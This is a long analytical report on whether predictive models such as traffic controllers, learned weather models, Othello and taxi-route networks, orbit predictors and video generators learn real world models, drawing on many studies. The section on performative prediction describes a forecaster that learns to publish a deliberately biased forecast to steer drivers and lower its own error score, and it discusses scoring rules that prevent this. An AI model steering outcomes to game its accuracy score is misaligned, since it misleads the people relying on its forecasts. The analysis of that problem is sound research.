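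When Surtrac expanded from nine junctions to 50, each junction's computer still had the same task of using vehicle counts to time its lights to minimise delay. Each computer communicates only with its neighbours, so adding a junction across town doesn't change its task. The system as a whole did become far more complex by one measure. If each junction has four phases, the number of possible combinations of lights rose from 262,144 to about a million trillion trillion.

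Traffic control is therefore a second piece of evidence against the complexity version. It is stronger than the climate record in one respect, because a controller at least has an objective that more ability could help it meet. A controller would probably score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, as Deep Blue does.

A controller can predict traffic without learning much about human life. Traffic depends on school terms, football matches and people's habits, so a defender could argue, with some justification, that predicting it across a whole city requires learning about them, particularly for forecasts made days ahead. But the controller needs to learn only how a match changes the number of cars. Surtrac does not need even that, because most of the cars it has to plan for in the next two minutes are already on the road.

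Better predictions would not settle what the controller should optimize either. A longer cycle of lights near a railway station might help drivers while making pedestrians wait longer. Franklin-Hodge argues that a smarter AI could not "solve" such trade-offs, because they depend on human values and policy choices. The deployed controllers described here optimize the objective their engineers set.

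### Forecasts that change the traffic

A program can also affect traffic without controlling any lights, by publishing a forecast that drivers act on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose a road takes 20 + *x*/50 minutes when *x* drivers use it. An app publishes a forecast of *t* minutes, and the longer the forecast, the more drivers stay away:

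*x* = 1000 − 25(*t* − 20)

| Published forecast (minutes) | Drivers who come | Actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 750 | 35 |
| 33.3 | 667 | 33.3 |
| 36 | 600 | 32 |
| 40 | 500 | 30 |

A forecast of 40 minutes keeps so many drivers away that the trip takes only 30. Only a forecast of 33.3 minutes comes true. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast that comes true in this way performatively stable, because it remains the best prediction for the data that result from publishing it.

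An app can find the stable forecast without knowing how drivers respond. If it publishes the previous day's travel time each morning, its forecasts run 40, 30, 35, 32.5, 33.75 and so on, and the error halves each day. But if 75 drivers, instead of 25, stay away for each extra minute forecast, the stable forecast is 28, and an app that starts at 30 publishes 30, 25, 32.5 and 21.25, with an error that grows each day.

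Early results on performative prediction avoided this problem by assuming that outcomes do not respond too sharply to forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) removes that assumption for yes-or-no outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which gives traffic as an example, proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability. In the case with 75 drivers, publishing the average of all past travel times instead of the latest one is enough to reach stability. The forecasts are then 30, 25, 28.75 and 28.1, and they approach 28.

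A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error, and this is how training for accuracy can reward a program for steering the outcome. Return to the first case, with 25 drivers per minute, and suppose that travel times now also vary by chance. Their standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 6 minutes when more than 600 drivers use the road and 1 minute otherwise. The average squared error of a forecast is:

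(forecast − average time)² + (standard deviation)²

The honest forecast of 33.3 has an error of 0 + 36 = 36. A forecast of 36 is 4 minutes too high on average, but its error is 16 + 1 = 17. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes 67 drivers avoid the road, which makes traffic there easier to predict.

A program can learn to do this only if, during training, its forecasts affect the outcome and are scored against what happens after publication. The training method also has to account for that effect, for instance by trying different forecasts and keeping the one with the smallest error. A program that only fits past travel times does not account for the effect of its forecasts on traffic, so it would settle near 33.3.

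*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that standard accuracy scores can fail to reward correct forecasts in such situations. Making the forecast conditional on whatever carries its influence, such as the number of drivers, helps, because "32 minutes if 600 drivers come" is right whatever the app publishes. But this is not always enough, because a forecaster could still gain by making easily predicted days more common. One of the paper's solutions is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true range of outcomes, leaving out the variation due to chance. In the example, this would remove the second term of the error, so 33.3 would score 0 and 36 would score 16.

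A forecaster that steers traffic through the number it publishes has become a controller. Publishing that number is its action, and improving its own score is its objective. Nobody wrote a rule for choosing actions, but training can supply one, so a predictor does not always need a separate planner before it can act. The forecaster is still a narrow system because it has only one number to publish and one score to improve.

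Some other forecasts have similar effects. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. A weather forecast may keep people away from a beach, but it barely affects whether rain falls there, so a weather model trained for accuracy has almost no opportunity to steer the weather. Climate projections could affect the climate over decades by changing emissions policy, but modellers already make them conditional on emissions and do not train climate models on how governments respond.

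## Experiments on weather models trained on data

Weather models trained on data test the prediction version of the argument better than physics-based models do, because they learn their entire prediction rule from training. Researchers have also measured how these models' errors fall as the models get larger, and several teams have tested them in situations missing from their training data.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

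Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old measurements with a physics-based model. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022. Each snapshot gives 71 quantities, such as the temperature at a particular height, at about a million points on the globe, for a total of about 74 million numbers.

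During training, the program takes one snapshot and predicts the next, six hours later. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real snapshot and slightly adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its rule, to reduce the average squared error. After many thousands of adjustments, the parameters stay fixed. A ten-day forecast then takes 40 steps, each starting from the previous prediction. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the finished models run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as physics-based ones.

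Training on squared error has the side effect of rewarding blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing a wind of 20 metres per second to one and leaving the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and has a squared error of 400 at each town the other half, an average of 200. Forecasting 10 metres per second for both towns always gives a squared error of 100 at each, even though neither town ever gets that wind.

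Newer models avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts, and training on another score, in which lower is better:

score = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts

In a large ensemble, if half the forecasts give a town 20 and half give it 0, the score is 10 − 5 = 5. If they all give it 10, the score is 10 − 0 = 10. Lower scores are better, so sharp but varied forecasts now score best.

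### The leading models of late 2026

Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026 and built it into Search, Gemini and Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which starts from two ECMWF estimates of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and the 12 latest hourly satellite images. One network converts these into 1,024 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe. A second network, with 32 layers, moves this description forward in time, and others convert the result into weather maps, cyclone tracks and temperatures at any chosen place. Random noise makes each of the 64 forecasts in the ensemble different.

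Rasp and colleagues trained a version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on 2024. Its errors for the upper air were roughly 5% lower than those of WeatherNext 2, enough to extend equally accurate forecasts by about six hours. This gain came a little over a year after WeatherNext 2, whereas at the traditional rate of improvement, one day per decade, it would have taken two and a half years. At weather stations left out of its training, WeatherNext 3 had short-range temperature errors up to 40% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

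Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5* describes an open model that adds 22 variables, hourly time steps and ensemble forecasts to the original Aurora. The model beat the same physics-based ensemble on 88.9% of the combinations of variable and forecast length that Microsoft tested.

ECMWF has its own family of learned models, AIFS. The two main ones run four times a day on a grid of about 30 kilometres and forecast up to 15 days ahead, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). In a six-week comparison in mid-2026, WeatherNext 3's upper-air errors in the first week of the forecast were about 10% lower than the AIFS ensemble's. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a version for longer forecasts that matches the skill of ECMWF's physics-based model in weeks two to six while using about 200 times less energy per forecast.

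All of these models depend on physics-based ones, which helped to produce their training data and still supply their starting states. They therefore partly learn physics that people had already written down, along with its errors. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a model that avoids this dependence by training only on observations from satellites, weather stations, ships, balloons and aircraft. It processes the latest 30 hours of readings in six-hour blocks to build its own starting state, then makes a forecast. ECMWF now runs a prototype every day. The prototype uses only part of the available data, but it is already good evidence that a program can learn to forecast without being given the equations.

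NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that calculates the large-scale flow from equations and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid to resolve. Traditional models represent those processes with parameterisations.

### How error falls as models grow

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five existing designs on ERA5 under the same conditions. In each case the error, an average of squared differences, followed a simple formula:

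error = α × *D*^(−β)

Here *D* is the amount of data processed during training, counting repeats, and α and β are constants for each design. Aurora had the highest β, 0.51, so ten times as much data cut its error by a factor of 3.2. For the design with the lowest β, 0.34, the factor was 2.2. Adding parameters also reduced the error predictably, although Huawei's Pangu-Weather gained little from them until it had processed more data.

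Yu and colleagues also compared wide networks, which store more numbers for each place, with deep ones, which perform more successive stages of calculation. At equal size, the wide networks did better in all five designs, and two designs did well with a single stage. Yu and colleagues infer that forecasting relies more on storing a rich description than on "deep sequential reasoning". If so, enlarging a weather model mainly improves its description of the air, and training puts little pressure on it to develop the long chains of reasoning that planning or mathematics seems to need. The finding may not hold for larger models, because Subramanian and colleagues used far more computing and found a slight preference for depth.

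Subramanian and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and longer training. They found that a tenfold increase in computing is best used to train a model about 3.8 times larger on about 2.7 times as many samples. This pattern held over a thousandfold increase in computing. At the top of that range, a plain model with 204 million parameters matched GraphCast, a leading Google DeepMind model from 2023, after training for about six hours on 32 chips. GraphCast had trained for about four weeks on 32 chips of a similar generation.

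Subramanian and colleagues then trained two larger models, using 5 and 37.5 times more computing, to see whether the trend would continue. Both models' errors levelled off before falling to the predicted level. The largest model, with 1.24 billion parameters, had gone through the same historical record about 14 times, and they think it had begun to fit the peculiarities of that record. Techniques that discourage overfitting narrowed the gap between its training and test errors but did not bring the model back to the trend.

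The record of past weather grows by only one year each year, however much computing is available. Developers can still look for more detailed data and other kinds of measurement. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues extended the training data back to 1959, added satellite images, rainfall estimates and station readings, and enlarged the network. The levelling off is therefore a limit of one dataset and one type of model, and may not be a limit of weather prediction. But the scaling studies support the prediction version only for weather, because they measured only how well larger models forecast wind and temperature.

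### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

A model could forecast well by matching patterns, without learning how one part of the atmosphere affects another. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested this on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and held it steady with a correction:

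next state = *N*(state) − [*N*(average) − average] + push

*N* is the trained model and "push" is an optional outside influence, such as extra heat. If the state equals the average and the push is zero, the next state is also the average, so any change must come from a disturbance the experimenters added.

Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training forbids it. Instead, the effects spread outwards at realistic speeds in all four of their experiments:

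- They warmed the tropical air near Indonesia by 0.1 °C per day. Over 20 days, waves spread into both hemispheres in a pattern familiar from theory, and were larger in the northern winter.
- They placed a trough of low pressure over the western Pacific. It grew into a chain of storms with fronts, as real ones do, but developed much less in summer conditions.
- They lowered the pressure in one layer of air and left the wind at zero. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low pressure at about 5 metres per second. By six hours, the wind had turned to blow around it, as the Earth's rotation requires.
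- They added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew into hurricanes and weaker ones did not. When they repeated a strong case with all moisture removed from the air, the storm died.

These are intervention tests, and Pangu-Weather did well on them although it had learned only from records. It had an advantage over a model trained on the road-sign table discussed earlier, because that table had no information about timing. ERA5 describes the atmosphere almost completely at one moment and again at the next, so the data include most causes of the next state. Natural variation also supplies many combinations of conditions. However, Hakim and Masanam judged the results mainly by their resemblance to theory and earlier studies, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The results therefore show that Pangu-Weather behaves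 realistically, but not exactly how accurate it is.

### Adapting to new variables

Developers have also reused weather models for other parts of the Earth system. *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025) reports that the original Aurora model, trained on more than a million hours of varied data, beat operational forecasts of air quality, ocean waves and cyclone tracks.

The adaptation can be quick. *Enabling joint chemical and meteorological data assimilation with an atmospheric foundation model* (2026) describes AuroraChem, a version of Aurora that forecasts both weather and chemicals in the air. Its developers continued Aurora's training on one year of weather and simulated chemistry, which took about two hours on a single chip and changed every parameter. They also had to change how the network reads its input and build a new output stage for the chemicals.

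*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner and Zampieri, 2026) added waves, sea ice and the ocean surface to an AIFS model. For nearly all the marine variables tested, the model's forecasts stayed useful about a day longer than those of physics-based models.

*Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM)* (Ozdemir, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on Aurora's design to handle incomplete and mixed data. ESFM combines weather maps, climate simulations, station readings and incomplete satellite images. It can predict temperature or humidity in regions where it receives no starting data, and its predictions stay consistent with the surrounding pressure and moisture. To do this, it must have learned how these quantities depend on one another.

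### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow extremely fast at first because small motions, such as those in thunderclouds, amplify them. The smaller the disturbance, the faster it initially grows. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it sets the limit on weather forecasting mentioned earlier.

In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig ran Pangu-Weather from slightly different starting states and compared it with the physics-based model ICON. When the differences were about as large as today's measurement errors, the two models behaved similarly. Tiny differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in ICON, but in Pangu-Weather they grew as slowly as large ones.

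If errors doubled every day whatever their size, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more days, and so on without limit. With the butterfly effect, each improvement adds less time than the one before. Pangu-Weather forecasts very well, but a planner who used it to decide whether to pay for better instruments would get a badly wrong answer.

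Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the fault to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on records of a toy system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The records varied in completeness. The network trained on the most complete records reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of the network trained on the coarsest. The coarse data let the network learn the average influence of the fast variables without reproducing their fast-growing errors.

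Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps came closer to reproducing it, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to predict past weather from present weather. This should be nearly impossible over more than a short time, because friction and mixing destroy information, and physics-based equations soon produce nonsense when run backwards. The network nevertheless gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching network trained to predict forwards. The researchers compare this with a video, which plays backwards as easily as forwards. But they do not conclude that models learn the weather only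 as one might learn a video, partly because of tests like those by Hakim and Masanam.

The newest models tested still have the problem. In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found it in several other designs, including Aurora and NeuralGCM. Chen and colleagues compared four ensemble models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each for five days in June 2021. Differences between forecasts grew realistically over thousands of kilometres. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM's forecasts began with less than a tenth of the expected spread and did not catch up. The other three models began with a realistic spread, which left little room for rapid growth. But energy in their simulated winds did not move from small scales to large ones as it should. It did in NeuralGCM, which calculates the large-scale flow from equations. The comparison used only one starting date and did not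 include WeatherNext 3 or Aurora 1.5.

These results weaken the prediction version's first premise, that predicting a system well in all circumstances requires capturing the processes that drive it. A defender can fairly reply that the premise is about predicting well in all circumstances, and these models fail in some. But then good scores on ordinary forecasts are not evidence that a model has captured the underlying processes, and in this case the model with the better score had captured less.

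### Storms and records beyond the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, a learned weather model, could predict tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres per hour) removed. They then tested both on Category 5 storms (at least 252 kilometres per hour) from 2018 to 2023.

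The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. Its training data included many weaker storms, but it did not extrapolate from them. It forecast global weather in general about as accurately as the full version, so its average score did not reveal the failure.

For other versions, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, from the training data. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from such storms elsewhere. This is real generalisation, since the data contain many clues to location and the model could have learned to forecast such storms only where it had examples of them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this translocation and cite later work that found it in forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of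 2024. The models can therefore forecast a familiar kind of event in a new place, but FourCastNet could not forecast an event stronger than any in its training data.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based model with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models usually have better average scores. But on record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model, whose equations do not depend on past records, had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the old record.

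It is still unclear whether the latest models have overcome this. Rasp and colleagues tested rain forecasts only up to 4 millimetres in six hours and left extreme rain for future work. WeatherNext 3 forecasts cyclone strength slightly better than its predecessor, but its ensembles are more often too narrow, which makes it overconfident. Microsoft reports that Aurora 1.5 cut errors in cyclone tracks by about a third compared with the original Aurora, but track errors don't measure how well it forecasts storm strength. Ozdemir and colleagues report accurate forecasts of the position and strength of Typhoon Doksuri in 2023, but stronger typhoons had occurred before it. None of these tests again removed strong storms from the training data, so they cannot show whether a newer model would extrapolate.

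### When a straight line did better

Physics-based climate models are slow to run, so researchers train faster programs to imitate their projections. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators*, compared one such program, a network called ClimaX with about 100 million parameters, with a method simple enough to do by hand:

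local change = local constant × global warming

A simple linear method predicts regional climate from average global warming. If a region has warmed 1.5 times as much as the world on average, the method predicts that 2 °C of global warming will warm it by 3 °C. On a standard test with four climate measures, this method beat ClimaX on three, including temperature and rainfall.

Noise was part of the reason. The test averaged only three simulations for each emissions pathway, and the networks had learned chance fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions. When Lütjens and colleagues used 50 simulations, the linear method was still better for temperature, but a neural network could beat it on rainfall. The result is therefore stronger evidence that small, noisy datasets can mislead than that networks cannot learn climate. It also shows that a network with millions of parameters can score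 well without having learned more about the climate than a linear model captures.

The leading weather models of 2026 are not evidence against this criticism, because they forecast days or weeks ahead and the criticism concerns decades. A model that forecasts next week well may still fail to predict how the climate responds to rising emissions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite experiments in which simplified learned models that lacked some variables failed to reproduce such responses.

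### What goes in and what comes out

| Model | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3 | Estimates of the atmosphere, satellite images, sunlight, maps of land and height | Wind, temperature, humidity, pressure, cloud, sunshine, rain, satellite images, cyclone position, size and strength |
| Aurora 1.5 | Estimates of the atmosphere | Wind, temperature, humidity, rain, cloud, sunshine |
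| AIFS with ocean surface | Estimates of the atmosphere, waves and sea ice | The same quantities later on |
| AI-DOP | Readings from satellites, stations, ships, balloons and aircraft | Predictions of such readings on a grid |
| ESFM | Weather maps, climate simulations, satellite and station data, with gaps | The same kinds of quantities, including where data were missing |
| NeuralGCM | An estimate of the atmosphere and random noise | Later states of the atmosphere |

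The models have become broader and more accurate, but every output in the table describes a physical condition at some place and time. None of the models takes instructions or chooses an action. WeatherNext 3 can give the probability that a cyclone will hit a town, but a person has to weigh evacuation against the risk of staying.

Transfer between these subjects is easier than it may look, because the wind that carries heat also carries ozone and raises waves. A model that has learned how air moves has therefore already learned much of what the new task requires. Of the uses Microsoft describes, the furthest from forecasting is by Terradot, a company that spreads crushed rock on fields to absorb carbon dioxide. Terradot uses Aurora's internal representation of the weather to help estimate how much carbon dioxide the rock removes. This is still transfer within the Earth system, because weather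 affects how fast rock dissolves.

To test whether a weather model has general ability, researchers could continue training it on language or logic puzzles, and train an identical new network from scratch on the same material. If the weather model learned faster than the new network, and its lead grew with the size of the original weather model, that would be evidence that learning to predict the atmosphere builds more general skills. Without this comparison, the weather model's success would prove little, because neural networks can learn many subjects when trained on them. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Subramanian and colleagues measured anything of this kind.

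## Experiments on models that simulate scenes, routes and orbits

Researchers know the exact rules behind board games, street maps and planetary orbits, so they can check whether a model that predicts well has also learned those rules, as the prediction version of the argument assumes. This is harder to check for a weather model, because nobody has a complete description of the atmosphere to compare with what the model has learned.

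### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The four central squares start full, so a game can be recorded as a list of at most 60 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves from such lists, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network has 25 million parameters, and over 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

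To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know who owns each disc, and a single move can change the owner of many discs. The experimenters looked for this information with a probe, a small program trained to read one fact from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process an input. The probe could recover the board position. This did not prove that Othello-GPT used the information, so the experimenters also edited the activations to match a different position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that the predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

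The first successful probes were fairly complex, so they may have computed the board state themselves instead of just reading it from the model's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of that doubt. It showed that a simple weighted sum of activations was enough to recover the board, provided the probe classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

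*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too learned the layout of the board. The Othello experiments are therefore good evidence for the prediction version's first premise, that training to predict a sequence can lead a network to track the hidden situation that produces it.

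### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network could learn a city in the same way. They represented taxi journeys through Manhattan as lists of directions, such as "north, north-east, east", each preceded by the origin and destination. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate networks, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on shortest paths, on shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and on random walks. On new journeys, the network trained on shortest paths gave the true shortest route 97% of the time.

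Counting legal turns is a poor way to test whether a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues designed two stricter tests. The compression test uses two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. For example, one drives a block east and then a block north, while the other drives north and then east. Any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other, so a network that has learned the map should accept the same continuations for both. The distinction test uses taxis at different corners and checks whether the network can identify the continuations that are legal from one corner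 but not from the other.

They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. In the table, compression and distinction are scored from 0 to 1, and the last three columns give the share of journeys that stayed on real streets and reached their destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
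|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time in the ordinary test. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-path network's success fell from 99% to 69%.

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's mistakes, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the streets of New York.

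Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence with at least 90% accuracy. In 89% of cases, they could also identify the intersection a legal move would lead to. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at another intersection near its destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from there. They also found a "goal compass", a pattern of activations that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

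The strange map came from a network that sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores about 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long, unusual journeys, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the network may act as if the taxi were somewhere else. Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by continually strengthening the correct signal. The share of journeys free of illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The explanation therefore accounts for many of the errors, but not all.

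It does not hold for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position equally reliably for only 17% of intersections in the network with altered street lengths and 13% in the shortest-path network, which had the poorest map even though it found the best routes.

A shortage of parameters does not explain this, because the network with altered lengths had 1.5 billion, as many as the random-walk network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi study with networks of different shapes and found that adding layers helped a lot, while widening the layers barely helped. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a narrow random-walk network with 48 layers and 88 million parameters completed 78% of the hard detours, compared with 63% for the network 17 times its size.

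The kind of training data mattered more. Random walks include turns that no taxi driver would make, so they show where every street leads. In this respect they resemble the experiment in which engineers switch a congestion sign on at random. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on artificially generated games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Records of real traffic are more like the shortest paths, so a simulator trained on them could predict drivers very well and still learn little about the streets that drivers avoid.

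### Good orbits and bad gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses in the 17th century, but his description could not be applied to much else. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation, or only something like Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

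Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet instead. If the network already relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows directly from masses and distances.

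The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data, to find the law the network was following. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)). Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but distance has no effect in this formula or in two of the others. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

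Part of this test may be unfair. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so little can be inferred about the mass from a list of positions. The comparison model did not have to infer the masses. However, the difficulty of inferring mass does not explain why three of the formulas left out distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

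A network of 109 million parameters is small by current standards, and a larger one might do better. But this network already predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravitation, so training had little error left to reduce. The same training therefore seems unlikely to push a larger network towards the law. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network did recover the law from orbits, after researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

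They also tested whether prior training on Othello helps a network learn new tasks about the board, a kind of comparison that is missing for weather models. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, trained each network on a few labelled games, and tested it on others. Two scores, each with a maximum of 1, measured whether the network gave the same label to games that reached the same position, and whether it could tell different positions apart. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 and 0.62 after learning Othello, while one with no prior training scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the four other network designs they tested, prior training raised the first score and lowered the second.

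The networks tended to treat positions that allowed the same next moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still drew a position with the correct legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the taxi network stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. This can be useful because confusing two such intersections does not cause an illegal turn.

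Taken with the earlier probes, these results suggest that a network can represent the board and use that representation to choose moves, yet fail to use it for a new task. The prediction version needs more than the existence of such a representation, because its fourth premise assumes that whatever a model has captured is available for general use.

### How video models produce a scene

Video models train on far more varied material than lists of moves or positions. In 2024 OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in a technical report, "Video Generation Models as World Simulators", and promoted such models as engines for simulating the physical world (*A Survey*, 2025).

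Sora and similar models use an encoder to compress video into a smaller grid of numbers. To make a new clip, the program fills such a grid with random noise, and a trained network removes the noise in many small steps, guided by a text prompt or some opening frames. A decoder then turns the result into pictures. The network works on all the frames together, so the end of a clip can influence the middle. This cannot happen in a climate model, which computes each state by applying *f* to the one before.

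An interactive model such as Genie 3 has to generate frames in order, one at a time, because the user's actions are not known in advance. Runway's GWM-1 is also interactive, and the Waymo World Model generates driving scenes for testing self-driving cars.

Google announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it adds sound and more realistic physics, and that only selected testers can use it so far. According to *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026), Gemini models plan in the background to keep the scene consistent, but long sessions still show visible faults. If Genie 4 keeps a world consistent for longer than Genie 3, part of the improvement may therefore come from a language model's planning rather than from better simulation.

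### Larger models in a world of moving balls

Public video models are trained on so much footage that nobody can be sure which situations are new to them. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes. The videos showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. Each model was given the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the average error in the balls' speed.

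For the rolling ball, the smallest model had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012, which is nearly perfect because the measuring method has an error of about 0.010. But when the balls' sizes or speeds were outside the training range, the same large model's error was 0.427. More data and more parameters brought no consistent improvement there. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew a hundredfold, and a larger model with 456 million parameters did no better.

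The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the nearest familiar example. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on videos of fast balls, some rolling left and some right, and then tested it with a slow ball. Sometimes the ball reversed direction after the opening frames, as though the model had matched it to a video of a ball going the other way. They trained another model only on red balls and blue squares. When it was given a red square, the square changed into a ball, and this kind of swap happened in all 1,400 tests. Colour had the most influence on which examples the models copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

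Larger models and more varied training data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four objects chosen out of eight, such as bars, jars and balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten for testing. After training on six combinations, their largest model produced physically implausible videos in 67% of tests. Training on 30 lowered the rate to 18%, and training on 60 lowered it to 10%. A smaller model trained on the same 60 had a rate of 24%.

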